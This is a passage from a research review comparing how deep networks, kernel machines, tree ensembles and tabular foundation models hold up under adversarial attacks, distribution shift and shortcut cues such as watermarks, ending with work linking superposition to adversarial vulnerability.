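The network's good result should be read with caution. It resisted pictures made for other models, but in the first experiment, pictures made for a particular network fooled that network almost every time. The pictures and the network were also tiny by current standards. The network had four convolutional layers followed by two layers of 100 units.

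The alterations also differed in size. For the network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine, Papernot and colleagues tuned the attack until the total change averaged 11.5% on their measure. Their method for decision trees had no such setting, and its changes averaged 1.05%. Pictures altered about a tenth as much would probably fool other models less often, so the low rates for tree-made pictures are weak evidence that attacks built on trees transfer poorly. The tree's last place is better supported, because every model received the same altered pictures.

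### Attacks aimed at each model directly

A fairer test of robustness uses attacks tailored to each model and allows them all the same amount of change to the input. Yadav and colleagues ran such a test on kernel machines and neural networks in 2026. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one up to a fixed limit.

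As the limit rose, the kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly. The gap in accuracy reached 40 percentage points in tasks with ten classes and 70 points in some tasks with two. In one test on handwritten Japanese characters, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 40/255, about 16% of the brightness range. A kernel machine trained with the logistic loss classified 73.4% of the characters correctly. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified 28.0% correctly, even though its training data included altered inputs, a method called adversarial training.

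The kernel machines also differed greatly from one another. Two others used the same kind of similarity measure as the robust one but different losses, and they kept only 12.5% and 16.2%. On that task, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice between a kernel machine and a network. On unaltered pictures, however, the robust kernel machine was less accurate than almost every other model in the study.

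A model can look robust because the attack is weak. Most attacks follow the gradient, and if the gradient near an input is uninformative, they can miss a nearby input that would fool the model. Yadav and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with an attack that needs no access to gradients. The kernel machines remained robust. One family of random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer and fit only the last layer, did much worse than before, so its earlier scores had been too high. However, the main attacks were developed for neural networks, and a better attack on kernel machines might narrow the gap.

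They also measured the smallest change that would flip each model's answer on 388 pictures of clothing. For the median picture, a kernel machine with no special training needed a larger change than the adversarially trained networks did. The comparison uses only pictures that every model classified correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain the result.

The ranking doesn't always hold, though. On CIFAR-10, LeNet was more robust than the kernel machines when the limit on the attack's changes applied to each pixel separately, and about equally robust when it applied to the whole picture. On photographs of house numbers, a recursive feature machine did best, because learning its own features raised its accuracy by 20 points, which more than made up for any loss of robustness.

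The deep network ranked first in 2016 but usually ranked behind the kernel machines in 2026. These results are compatible because the 2016 ranking used pictures made to fool a different model, and its support vector machine was linear. Larger networks are not necessarily more robust, either. WideResNet, which is far larger than LeNet, was more accurate on unaltered pictures but lost accuracy faster under attack.

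### Attacks on loans, web addresses and patient records

Deep networks are unusually well suited to images, but banks and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, where boosted decision trees were the usual choice for years. That has changed with tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on many, mostly artificial tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, they predict the remaining labels through in-context learning. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they now frequently outperform boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

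In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two tabular foundation models, five older deep networks and two kinds of tree ensemble. The data were loan applications, possible phishing web addresses and intensive care records. An altered row had to remain possible, so the attacker couldn't, for instance, enter a negative salary. The attack first followed the gradient and then ran an evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising alterations and varies them further.

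The table shows six of the nine models. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in the class of interest, such as phishing addresses, that the model recognised before and after the attack.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trees) | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG (deep network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
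| TabNet (deep network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

STG and TabNet are both deep networks, but STG ranked first of the nine models on every dataset, while TabNet was last or within a point of last. The random forest was second best on loans and web addresses and second worst on intensive care, although it had recognised fewer than half of the intensive care cases even before the attack. Whether a model is "deep" or "tree-based" is therefore a very weak predictor of how it will do under attack.

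These results may also overstate how well the trees resist attack. Trees have no gradients, so only the search half of the attack worked on them. When Djilani and colleagues gave the random forest loan applications altered to fool VIME, another of the deep networks, its score fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the attack aimed at the forest itself. In this case an attacker does better by training a network and reusing the inputs altered to fool it, much as in the 2016 experiments. The effect depends on the data, however, and on web addresses, inputs made for VIME left the forest at 80.5%.

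Simpler models are also vulnerable. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) tested one attack, which uses only a model's outputs, on logistic regression, a decision tree, three tree ensembles and two transformers (the type of network behind large language models). It reports that models for tabular data, including state-of-the-art designs, are fragile.

Adversarial training helps different model types in similar ways. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) applied it to logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer that predict which borrowers will default. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random defaulter above a random borrower who repays, so guessing would score 0.5. When the attack in testing matched the one in training, all three models scored far higher than versions trained on clean data, with top scores of 0.948 for logistic regression, 0.959 for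 the network and 0.980 for the transformer.

Those figures are probably too high. The logistic regression scored only 0.904 when trained and tested on clean data, and altered data should be harder. The likely reason is that gradient attacks compute the alteration from the true label. For logistic regression, this moves every defaulter's data in one direction and everyone else's in the other, so a model trained on such data can learn to infer the label from the alteration. A different kind of attack would not reveal the label this way.

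### One line for old and new accuracy

Most changes in data are not caused by an attacker. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different distribution. For CIFAR-10, one of the different distributions was CIFAR-10.2, a second set of photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. The models ranged from logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines to modern deep networks.

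The 1,060 models fell almost exactly on one straight line when their accuracy on the new data was plotted against their accuracy on the old data. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in new accuracy (R² = 0.997). The classical models were on the same line as the deep networks.

The line is straight only on stretched axes. Each accuracy goes through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which makes the step from 98% to 99% about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The line then has the form

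Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted it to the neural networks in the same collection and got a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for CIFAR-10.2. A model with 95% accuracy on the old photographs should then get about 84% on the new ones, and one with 80% should get about 64%.

Every model on the line was less accurate on the new photographs, but how much accuracy fell depended on how accurate the model had been on the old ones, and hardly at all on its type. Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the models, stopped training early, and trained on as little as 1% of the data. These changes affected accuracy on both sets of photographs, but the models stayed on the same line. Deep networks did better than logistic regression on the new photographs by about as much as one would expect from their lead on the old ones.

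Earlier theory gave no reason to expect such regularity. It limits the gap between old and new accuracy according to how different the two distributions are, but within that limit new accuracy could take almost any value. Miller and colleagues offered a simple model that produces a line. In it, the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift changes the distance between the clouds' centres and how spread out the clouds are, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. A linear classifier is affected only by movement along the direction set by its weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to that one, so the push changes stretched accuracy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The other two changes produce the line because they multiply every classifier's stretched accuracy by the same factor.

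This also shows why models with the same ordinary accuracy, and similar accuracy on naturally changed data, can differ widely in accuracy under attack. An attacker who knows a model's weights shifts the input along them, as in the linear derivation.

The proof covers only linear classifiers and round clouds of data points, and real images are more complicated. But it implies that the linear fit should weaken if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size, and tests on CIFAR-10 photographs supported this. Adding the same amount of random noise in every direction changes the shape, and R² fell to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

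Extra training data could also move a model off the line. Networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on it. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lost less accuracy between the two test sets than the line predicts. For photographs from wildlife cameras, even models trained first on ImageNet and then on the wildlife data followed a different line. So when a large pre-trained network holds up better than a classical model, the reason may be its training data more than how it represents that data.

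### Tissue slides and other states

The line was a poor fit for results on a medical task. The models had to decide whether a small patch of tissue contained tumour, and the new slides came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is what guessing would get, to 95% at the new one.

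Miller and colleagues included both neural networks and random-feature models in this test and saw no precise trend across them. Comparing two such models' accuracy on the original data would give a hospital almost no indication of which would work on new data. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten runs, so unlucky training runs alone do not explain it. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. The models may have relied on different shortcuts, or the test set may have behaved like a much smaller one because patches from the same slide look so alike. Consistent with the second explanation, filling the test set with near-copies in a CIFAR-10 simulation made results on new data more erratic.

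Random-feature models have fixed features, so a collapse at a new hospital can't be attributed to learned features in general. However, the test doesn't show whether the two types were equally likely to collapse, which an engineer choosing between them would need to know.

Evidence on tables is newer and thinner. In July 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still described the behaviour of these models under distribution shift as underexplored. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives one useful comparison, with data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Each model trained on one state and then faced another:

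| Model | Average score, same state | Average score, other state | Worst group, other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 77.9 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost | 79.1 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 78.9 | 78.0 | 64.1 |
| TabICL | 79.6 | 78.3 | 64.5 |

All four models scored about one point lower when tested on data from a different state than the one they were trained on, and their scores there differed by at most two points. The gap between the average and the worst-served group was about 14 points for every model, so replacing the network with a tree-based model would do little for that group. The gap was nearly as large when the models were trained and tested in the same state.

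### Networks that agree with one another

Two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different inputs, so Baek and colleagues measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. They studied hundreds of networks across more than 20 changes in the data.

When the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreements fell on nearly the same line. For satellite photographs from later years, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On the tissue slides, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

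This is useful because measuring agreement requires no labels. For example, CIFAR-10.1 is another re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set. An engineer with several networks can run them on the new photographs, count how often they agree, and fit a line. For a network with 95% accuracy on the old photographs, that line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new ones, while a line fitted using the true labels predicts 87.9%.

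A refined version of this method was off by about 2 percentage points or less on most of the changes where a line appeared. It was off by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes differed measurably, and by 5.5 on the tissue slides. For the slides, the engineer could at least have seen from the scattered agreements that the estimate was unreliable.

Baek and colleagues then tried other types of model on CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, including logistic regression, random forests, nearest neighbours, kernel support vector machines and random-feature models. Their accuracies fell on the same line as the networks'. Several of these types also had straight agreement lines, in this test or others, but the slope or height differed from that of the accuracy line. The two lines matched only for neural networks. The same method would give a wrong estimate for a group of random forests,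 although the estimate would look just as precise.

The mistakes of neural networks thus seem to overlap in a way that those of other learned models do not. The match holds between convolutional networks and transformers, which have quite different designs, and even between successive snapshots of one network during training. Pairs of poor networks show it too, so it isn't a by-product of high accuracy. Neural networks lose as much accuracy as the line predicts for any model, but their loss, unlike that of other models, can be estimated before anybody has labelled the new data.

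Baek and colleagues don't explain the match, and nobody else has. Learned features are an obvious candidate, because random-feature models, which resemble networks in form but have fixed features, don't show the match. But networks also differ from the other model types in how training proceeds and in the number of layers. Freezing some layers and training the rest, as in the experiment with photographs of glasses, could help separate these possibilities.

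### Easy questions, asked more than once

All of these tests give a model one try at each input. One try is enough for a logistic regression, because the same input always produces the same output. A large language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on another.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for current models. Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the example of listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

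The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five would have scored 100% if one success in several tries had been enough, so they could do every kind of task in the exam, but not dependably. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

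Some of the drop is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The 97% figure is the relevant one for a person who asks one question, but the stricter four-in-a-row figure is more informative for a company that has a model carry out the same step thousands of times a day.

The exam is also harder than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models make silly mistakes in ordinary use. Google reports significant progress on the exam over the following six months.

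A word-count filter or a set of boosted trees can't take this exam, so there are no results from other types of model to compare with these. Inconsistency between identical tries probably has a different cause from inconsistency between close variants. The first can come from random word choice, which is a setting in how people run the model rather than a property of its features. The second is more like the sensitivity to small changes that logistic regression and decision trees also have, except that here nobody chose the changes to fool the model. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

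## Tests of whether different model types rely on the wrong cue

A model that fails at a new hospital may have relied on the colour of the stain, the scanner, or something nobody has thought of, and its accuracy alone can't show which. To find out, researchers change one cue in the test data, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model's answer changes.

### A watermark on pictures of horses

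PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models that recognise the collection's 20 kinds of object, including horses.

The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, starts from hand-designed descriptors, each summarising the directions of the edges in a small patch of the picture. The program compares these descriptors with 256 typical patterns, records the deviations separately for eight areas of the picture, and passes the result to a linear support vector machine. Its features are partly learned, because it finds the typical patterns from the training pictures, but it doesn't use the labels in that step. The other model is a deep convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then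 further on VOC pictures.

The two models found horses about equally well. Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. It was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then traced individual decisions back to the pixels with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for "horse", divides that score among the units of the last layer, divides each unit's share among its inputs, and continues down to the picture. In the basic version, input i receives

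Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the amount that input i contributed to that unit, and Σₖ zₖⱼ is the total from all of the unit's inputs. If a unit has a share of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The shares of all the pixels add up to the original score, and plotting them gives a heatmap.

The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest on a copyright watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

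A heatmap depends on the rule for dividing the score, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they erased the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

Most horse pictures had no watermark, and in those the classifier relied on other cues. A program that grouped its heatmaps found four main patterns: the horse and rider, the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide pictures, and the hurdles at riding competitions. The classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", whereas the network still treated the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat.

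### Deep networks that used the watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference. First, the Fisher vector method keeps separate numbers for each area of a picture, so a linear classifier can give a lot of weight to whatever tends to appear in one corner. Second, the network had already trained on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied than VOC and includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it had useful features for horses before it trained on any VOC picture. The two models also learned from different editions of VOC. The Fisher vector classifier used the 2007 edition, in which the researchers found the watermarks, while the network used the 2012 edition and may have had less opportunity to pick them up.

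Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, trained VGG16, a deep network, on the 2007 edition. They computed many heatmaps for the same picture, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and took the 5th percentile of each pixel's values. A pixel that is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in about 95% of the heatmaps. In their example, the watermark was positive at the 5th percentile, so this network was using it.

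Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found the same thing in a different task. They trained a deep network to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and VOC horse pictures as anomalies. The network gave high anomaly scores to watermarks, bars and fences. ImageNet also contains horses, so the watermark may have been a better cue than the horse for telling the two sets apart.

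Both studies show that the watermark raised the network's score, but neither erased the watermark, so the network might still have recognised the horse without it.

The method of explanation probably doesn't account for the disagreement. Editing the pictures confirmed the 2019 contrast without any heatmap, and the network of Liznerski and colleagues produces its heatmap directly, then adds up the values to get its score. Depth alone can't have protected the 2019 network, because all three networks were deep. Design details could still matter. Each value in the anomaly network's heatmap depends on a patch of only 62 by 62 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, so a small mark in the corner can add to the score independently of the horse.

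Pre-training is the most plausible explanation, but Bykov and colleagues don't state whether their network was pre-trained. To test this directly, researchers could train the same architecture on the 2007 pictures twice, once with ImageNet pre-training and once without, and then erase the watermark from every test picture.

### Where a false cue enters a network

Pre-training doesn't protect a network against every watermark. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) took four kinds of network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. In 127 of every 128 photographs, the digit matched the class, such as an 8 for ships. They then tested the networks on photographs with random digits. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, got 25.3% of them wrong, compared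 with 4.3% when it had trained on random digits. The error rates of the other three networks rose at least fivefold. But the digits were a far more reliable cue than the watermark on the horse pictures, so pre-training may still help against weaker cues.

To find out which layers were responsible, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. They trained hybrids whose blocks learned from different versions of the data.

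In some hybrids, the early blocks learned from random digits and the later blocks from matching digits. If such a hybrid makes fewer errors than a network trained entirely on matching digits, that network's early blocks must have been encoding the false cue. Other hybrids reversed this order. If these make more errors than a network trained entirely on random digits, their early blocks have lost some of the true features. All the blocks trained at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours. Moving the boundary between early and later blocks one block at a time showed how much each block added.

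A repeat of this experiment used photographs of faces. The task was to recognise blond hair, and in the misleading training data nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The table gives each ResNet-18 block's share of the extra error, in percent. A negative share means the block slightly reduced the extra error.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer |
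|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: encoding the false cue | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Digits: losing the true features | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Faces: encoding the false cue | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Faces: losing the true features | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the false cue and deeper layers mostly lose the true one. The claim about deeper layers held in all four networks and on a third dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, with the final layer accounting for 67% to 88% of the loss of the true cue. Whether shallow layers encode the false cue depends on what the cue is. A digit in the corner entered mostly by the fourth block, but a person's sex entered mostly in the fifth, presumably because it takes more processing to recognise. No single block explained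 the whole effect in any experiment, so an engineer could not remove the shortcut by replacing one layer.

The final layer computes a weighted sum of features, much as logistic regression does. By the figures in the table, a ResNet-18 whose features came from matching digits, but whose final layer learned from random ones, would have an error of about 9.4% instead of 25.3%. Most of the added error therefore comes from giving too little weight to true features that are still available, which can also happen in fixed-feature models. The remaining 5 points above the clean network's 4.3% come from damage to the features themselves, which can't happen when the features are fixed.

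The opposite hybrid, in which only the final layer learned from matching digits, did better still, and its error stayed close to 4.3%. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features below it, so it can use only the information they contain, and training on random digits had left them with hardly any information about the digit in the corner. For faces, the final layer's share of the encoding was larger, up to 17.5% in one network. Training features this way requires data in which the cue is random, which an engineer who hasn't noticed a cue such as a watermark doesn't have.

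### Features that people specified

If features determine which cues a model can use, the people who specify the features might be able to exclude false cues. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tested a case where certain information is provably irrelevant.

An optimisation algorithm searches for the lowest value of a function. Different algorithms suit different functions, so engineers train a model to predict, from a sample of a function's values, which algorithm will do best. Some algorithms use only the order of the values, not the size of the differences between them. If someone stretches the values unevenly but keeps their order, these algorithms take exactly the same steps as before. The correct prediction stays the same, but many of the features that describe the function change. Tanaka and colleagues call this the Rubber Ruler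 Test.

The study used 24 standard functions of ten variables, with 100 variants of each for training and 10 others for testing, and ran each algorithm 31 times on every variant. The model had to predict how likely one algorithm was to beat another from 59 features that earlier researchers had specified, computed from 500 sampled points. Stretching can't affect 36 of these features, because they depend only on the positions of the points or the order of their heights, but it changed the other 23.

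The table gives R², on which a model scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

| Features | Model | Original heights | Stretched heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 specified features | Neural network | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| All 59 specified features | Random forest | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| All 59 specified features | XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Only the 36 unaffected features | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.45 |
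| 48 learned features | Neural network | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 59 features computed from ranks | Neural network | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 48 learned features computed from ranks | Neural network | 0.62 | 0.62 |

All three types of model relied on information that the algorithms ignore, even though people had specified every feature. The 36 safe features were always available to the models. On stretched heights, a network given only those 36 features did better than one given all 59.

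The learned features came from Deep-ELA, a network that other researchers had already trained to describe landscapes. The difference between the fall to 0.13 and the fall to 0.23 means little. With four other random stretchings, the 59 specified features scored between −0.04 and 0.13, and with a random forest the learned features did slightly better than the specified ones (0.20 against 0.17). In this test, models relied on the shortcut about as much with learned features as with specified ones.

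Replacing each height with its rank also fixed the problem for both model types. This removes the irrelevant information before any features are computed, and stretching the heights then no longer lowered the scores at all. Using ranks does lower the score on the original heights, so a team that looked only at ordinary test results would choose the version with the shortcut. Giving the network the original features as well as the rank-based ones brought the problem back, with an R² of 0.25 on stretched heights. Training the network on stretched copies of the landscapes, without removing any features, raised R² from 0.24 to 0.58 on kinds of stretching absent from training, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.75 on the original heights.

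The test landscapes were new variants of the same 24 functions, so some features may only help a model recognise the function. When the researchers left a whole function out of training, every version of the model had an R² below zero. After they accounted for the choice of functions, the full feature set's score still clearly fell, but it was no longer clear that the full set did worse than the 36 safe features.

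Tanaka and colleagues also define a shortcut formally, by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part gives information about the answer that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use it gives none. The mail server in the two-cue spam example fits this definition, but the shortcut in the XOR proof does not, because the core numbers already determine every label. The definition therefore covers false cues that improve the fit to the training data, but not those that a network picks up only because they are easier to learn.

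Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three meanings in current use: a feature that stops working after a distribution shift, a feature with no causal connection to the label, and a feature that small deliberate changes can disrupt. The paper's own definition compares two features by how strongly a model wrongly relies on each when they conflict. It proves that if a task has a fully correct feature, any model with an accuracy above 0% and below 100% has a shortcut relative to that feature. Under this definition, almost every model has shortcuts, so their presence can't distinguish deep learning from other types of AI.

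### Which cues a person could foresee

Tanaka and colleagues found the 36 safe features by reading the definitions of all 59. The 48 learned features had no definitions, and all 48 changed when the researchers stretched the heights.

Features that people specify are not always easy to check. The Fisher vector classifier describes each picture with more than 300,000 numbers, and no single number represents a watermark. The people who designed its descriptors were hardly better able to predict that it would rely on watermarks than people who train a deep network. A short list of named measurements is much easier to review.

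A network can extract cues from chest X-rays without being given a list of them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other did, so knowing the hospital system made the diagnosis much easier to guess. A network could identify the hospital system from the image alone in more than 99.9% of cases.

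The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system. Guessing would score 0.5. The hospitals differed in more than their pneumonia rates, so the researchers also selected training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each system. When the rate at one system was ten times the rate at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those two systems than it did after training with equal rates, but it did no better on X-rays from the third.

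A logistic regression would do the same if someone gave it a column naming the hospital. But a person reviewing the columns could question that one, just as a doctor could question a pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Deleting the column would remove the model's most direct way to identify the hospital. The X-ray network had no such column but could identify the hospital from the pixels.

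Even preparing the data can create a cue. The network that ignored the watermark in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues accepted only square pictures, so a program padded the others into squares with strips of repeated border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, the border is usually plain blue sky, and the network learned to use the plain strips as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

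These studies give no reason to think that shortcuts require learned features, and they don't establish that learned features make shortcuts more frequent. There is better evidence that learning features from raw data widens the range of cues a model can use, which makes people less likely to foresee which wrong cue it will use. The wider range also includes better cues. For example, the network that used the blue strips could also recognise a shipwreck on dry land.

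## Experiments that change a network's internal representations

Researchers change a network's internal representations to learn how it encodes a feature and what else changes when that encoding does. Erasing a watermark from a photograph, by contrast, shows only whether a model relied on it. Researchers may force the network to pack its features more tightly, add a feature to its internal activity, or block one during training. These experiments have produced evidence about adversarial examples and about bad behaviour that spreads from one narrow subject to many others.

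### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of a network encodes each input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers who study networks' internals usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network can represent three features by placing their directions 120° apart. This is a simple case of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

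To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the list with that feature's direction. Directions of length 1 that are 120° apart have a dot product of −0.5. If an input contains features A, B and C in amounts a, b and c, the reading of A is therefore

a − 0.5b − 0.5c

An input with only A, at full strength, gives readings of 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. Many networks set negative values to zero after each layer, which makes all three readings correct. Superposition causes little error as long as most features are absent from most inputs. But if somebody adds B and C at a strength of 0.6 each, the reading of A drops to 0.4, although the amount of A hasn't changed. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss A.

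If an attacker changes more features, each change can be much smaller. If 100 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with A's direction, and an attacker raises each by 0.05, the reading of A rises by 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such a combination, but an attacker can search for one. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples relies on a similar sum, over pixels instead of overlapping features.

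### Packing features more tightly

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. A network stores more features when each one is rare, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying the chance that a feature was present in the training data, from 100% to 10% across 30 networks. They then altered the inputs by 10% of the inputs' average size, in whatever direction most increased the reconstruction error.

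The networks generally became more vulnerable as superposition increased, except for one dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. With another attack, which Elhage and colleagues had designed for these networks in 2022, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so superposition wasn't the only thing that varied. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping feature rarity fixed and training the networks adversarially. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension.

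Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap more directly. Their inputs list pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has two linear layers with m dimensions between them. Because the task has a known rule, the researchers could recalculate the right answer after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

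When m equalled k, each class had its own direction at right angles to the others, and all 1,000 attacks attempted at each size of change failed. Robustness fell steadily as the researchers added classes while holding m fixed. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

The lack of successful attacks may seem to contradict the linear derivation, in which small changes to many inputs always shift a weighted sum. The sums shift here too. But a network that totals the evidence correctly changes its answer only when the right answer changes, so the shift isn't an error. Errors begin when evidence for one class also counts for or against another. The best attack from class j to class k changes the inputs in the direction

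δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ holds the first layer's weights and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions of the two classes. Each input moves in proportion to how well its own class's direction lines up with the difference between them. Attacks found by an ordinary gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

This also suggests why inputs altered to fool one model often fool another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting values arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

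Both layers here are linear, so this weakness doesn't depend on non-linear layers. It doesn't strictly depend on learning either. A word-count filter could save memory by letting several words share one counter. A legitimate message containing a harmless word that shares a counter with "free" would then look more like spam.

### From toy networks to image classifiers

The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. They tested whether an attack that made a network mistake, say, a truck for a car also affected the other classes in the pattern predicted from the overlap. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.

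A network can also develop a narrow layer without being designed to have one. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 at the weakest setting to 6 at the strongest. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

So attacks on these classifiers exploit overlap when there is a lot of it. But attacks also succeeded on the ten-dimensional version, where they showed little sign of exploiting it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

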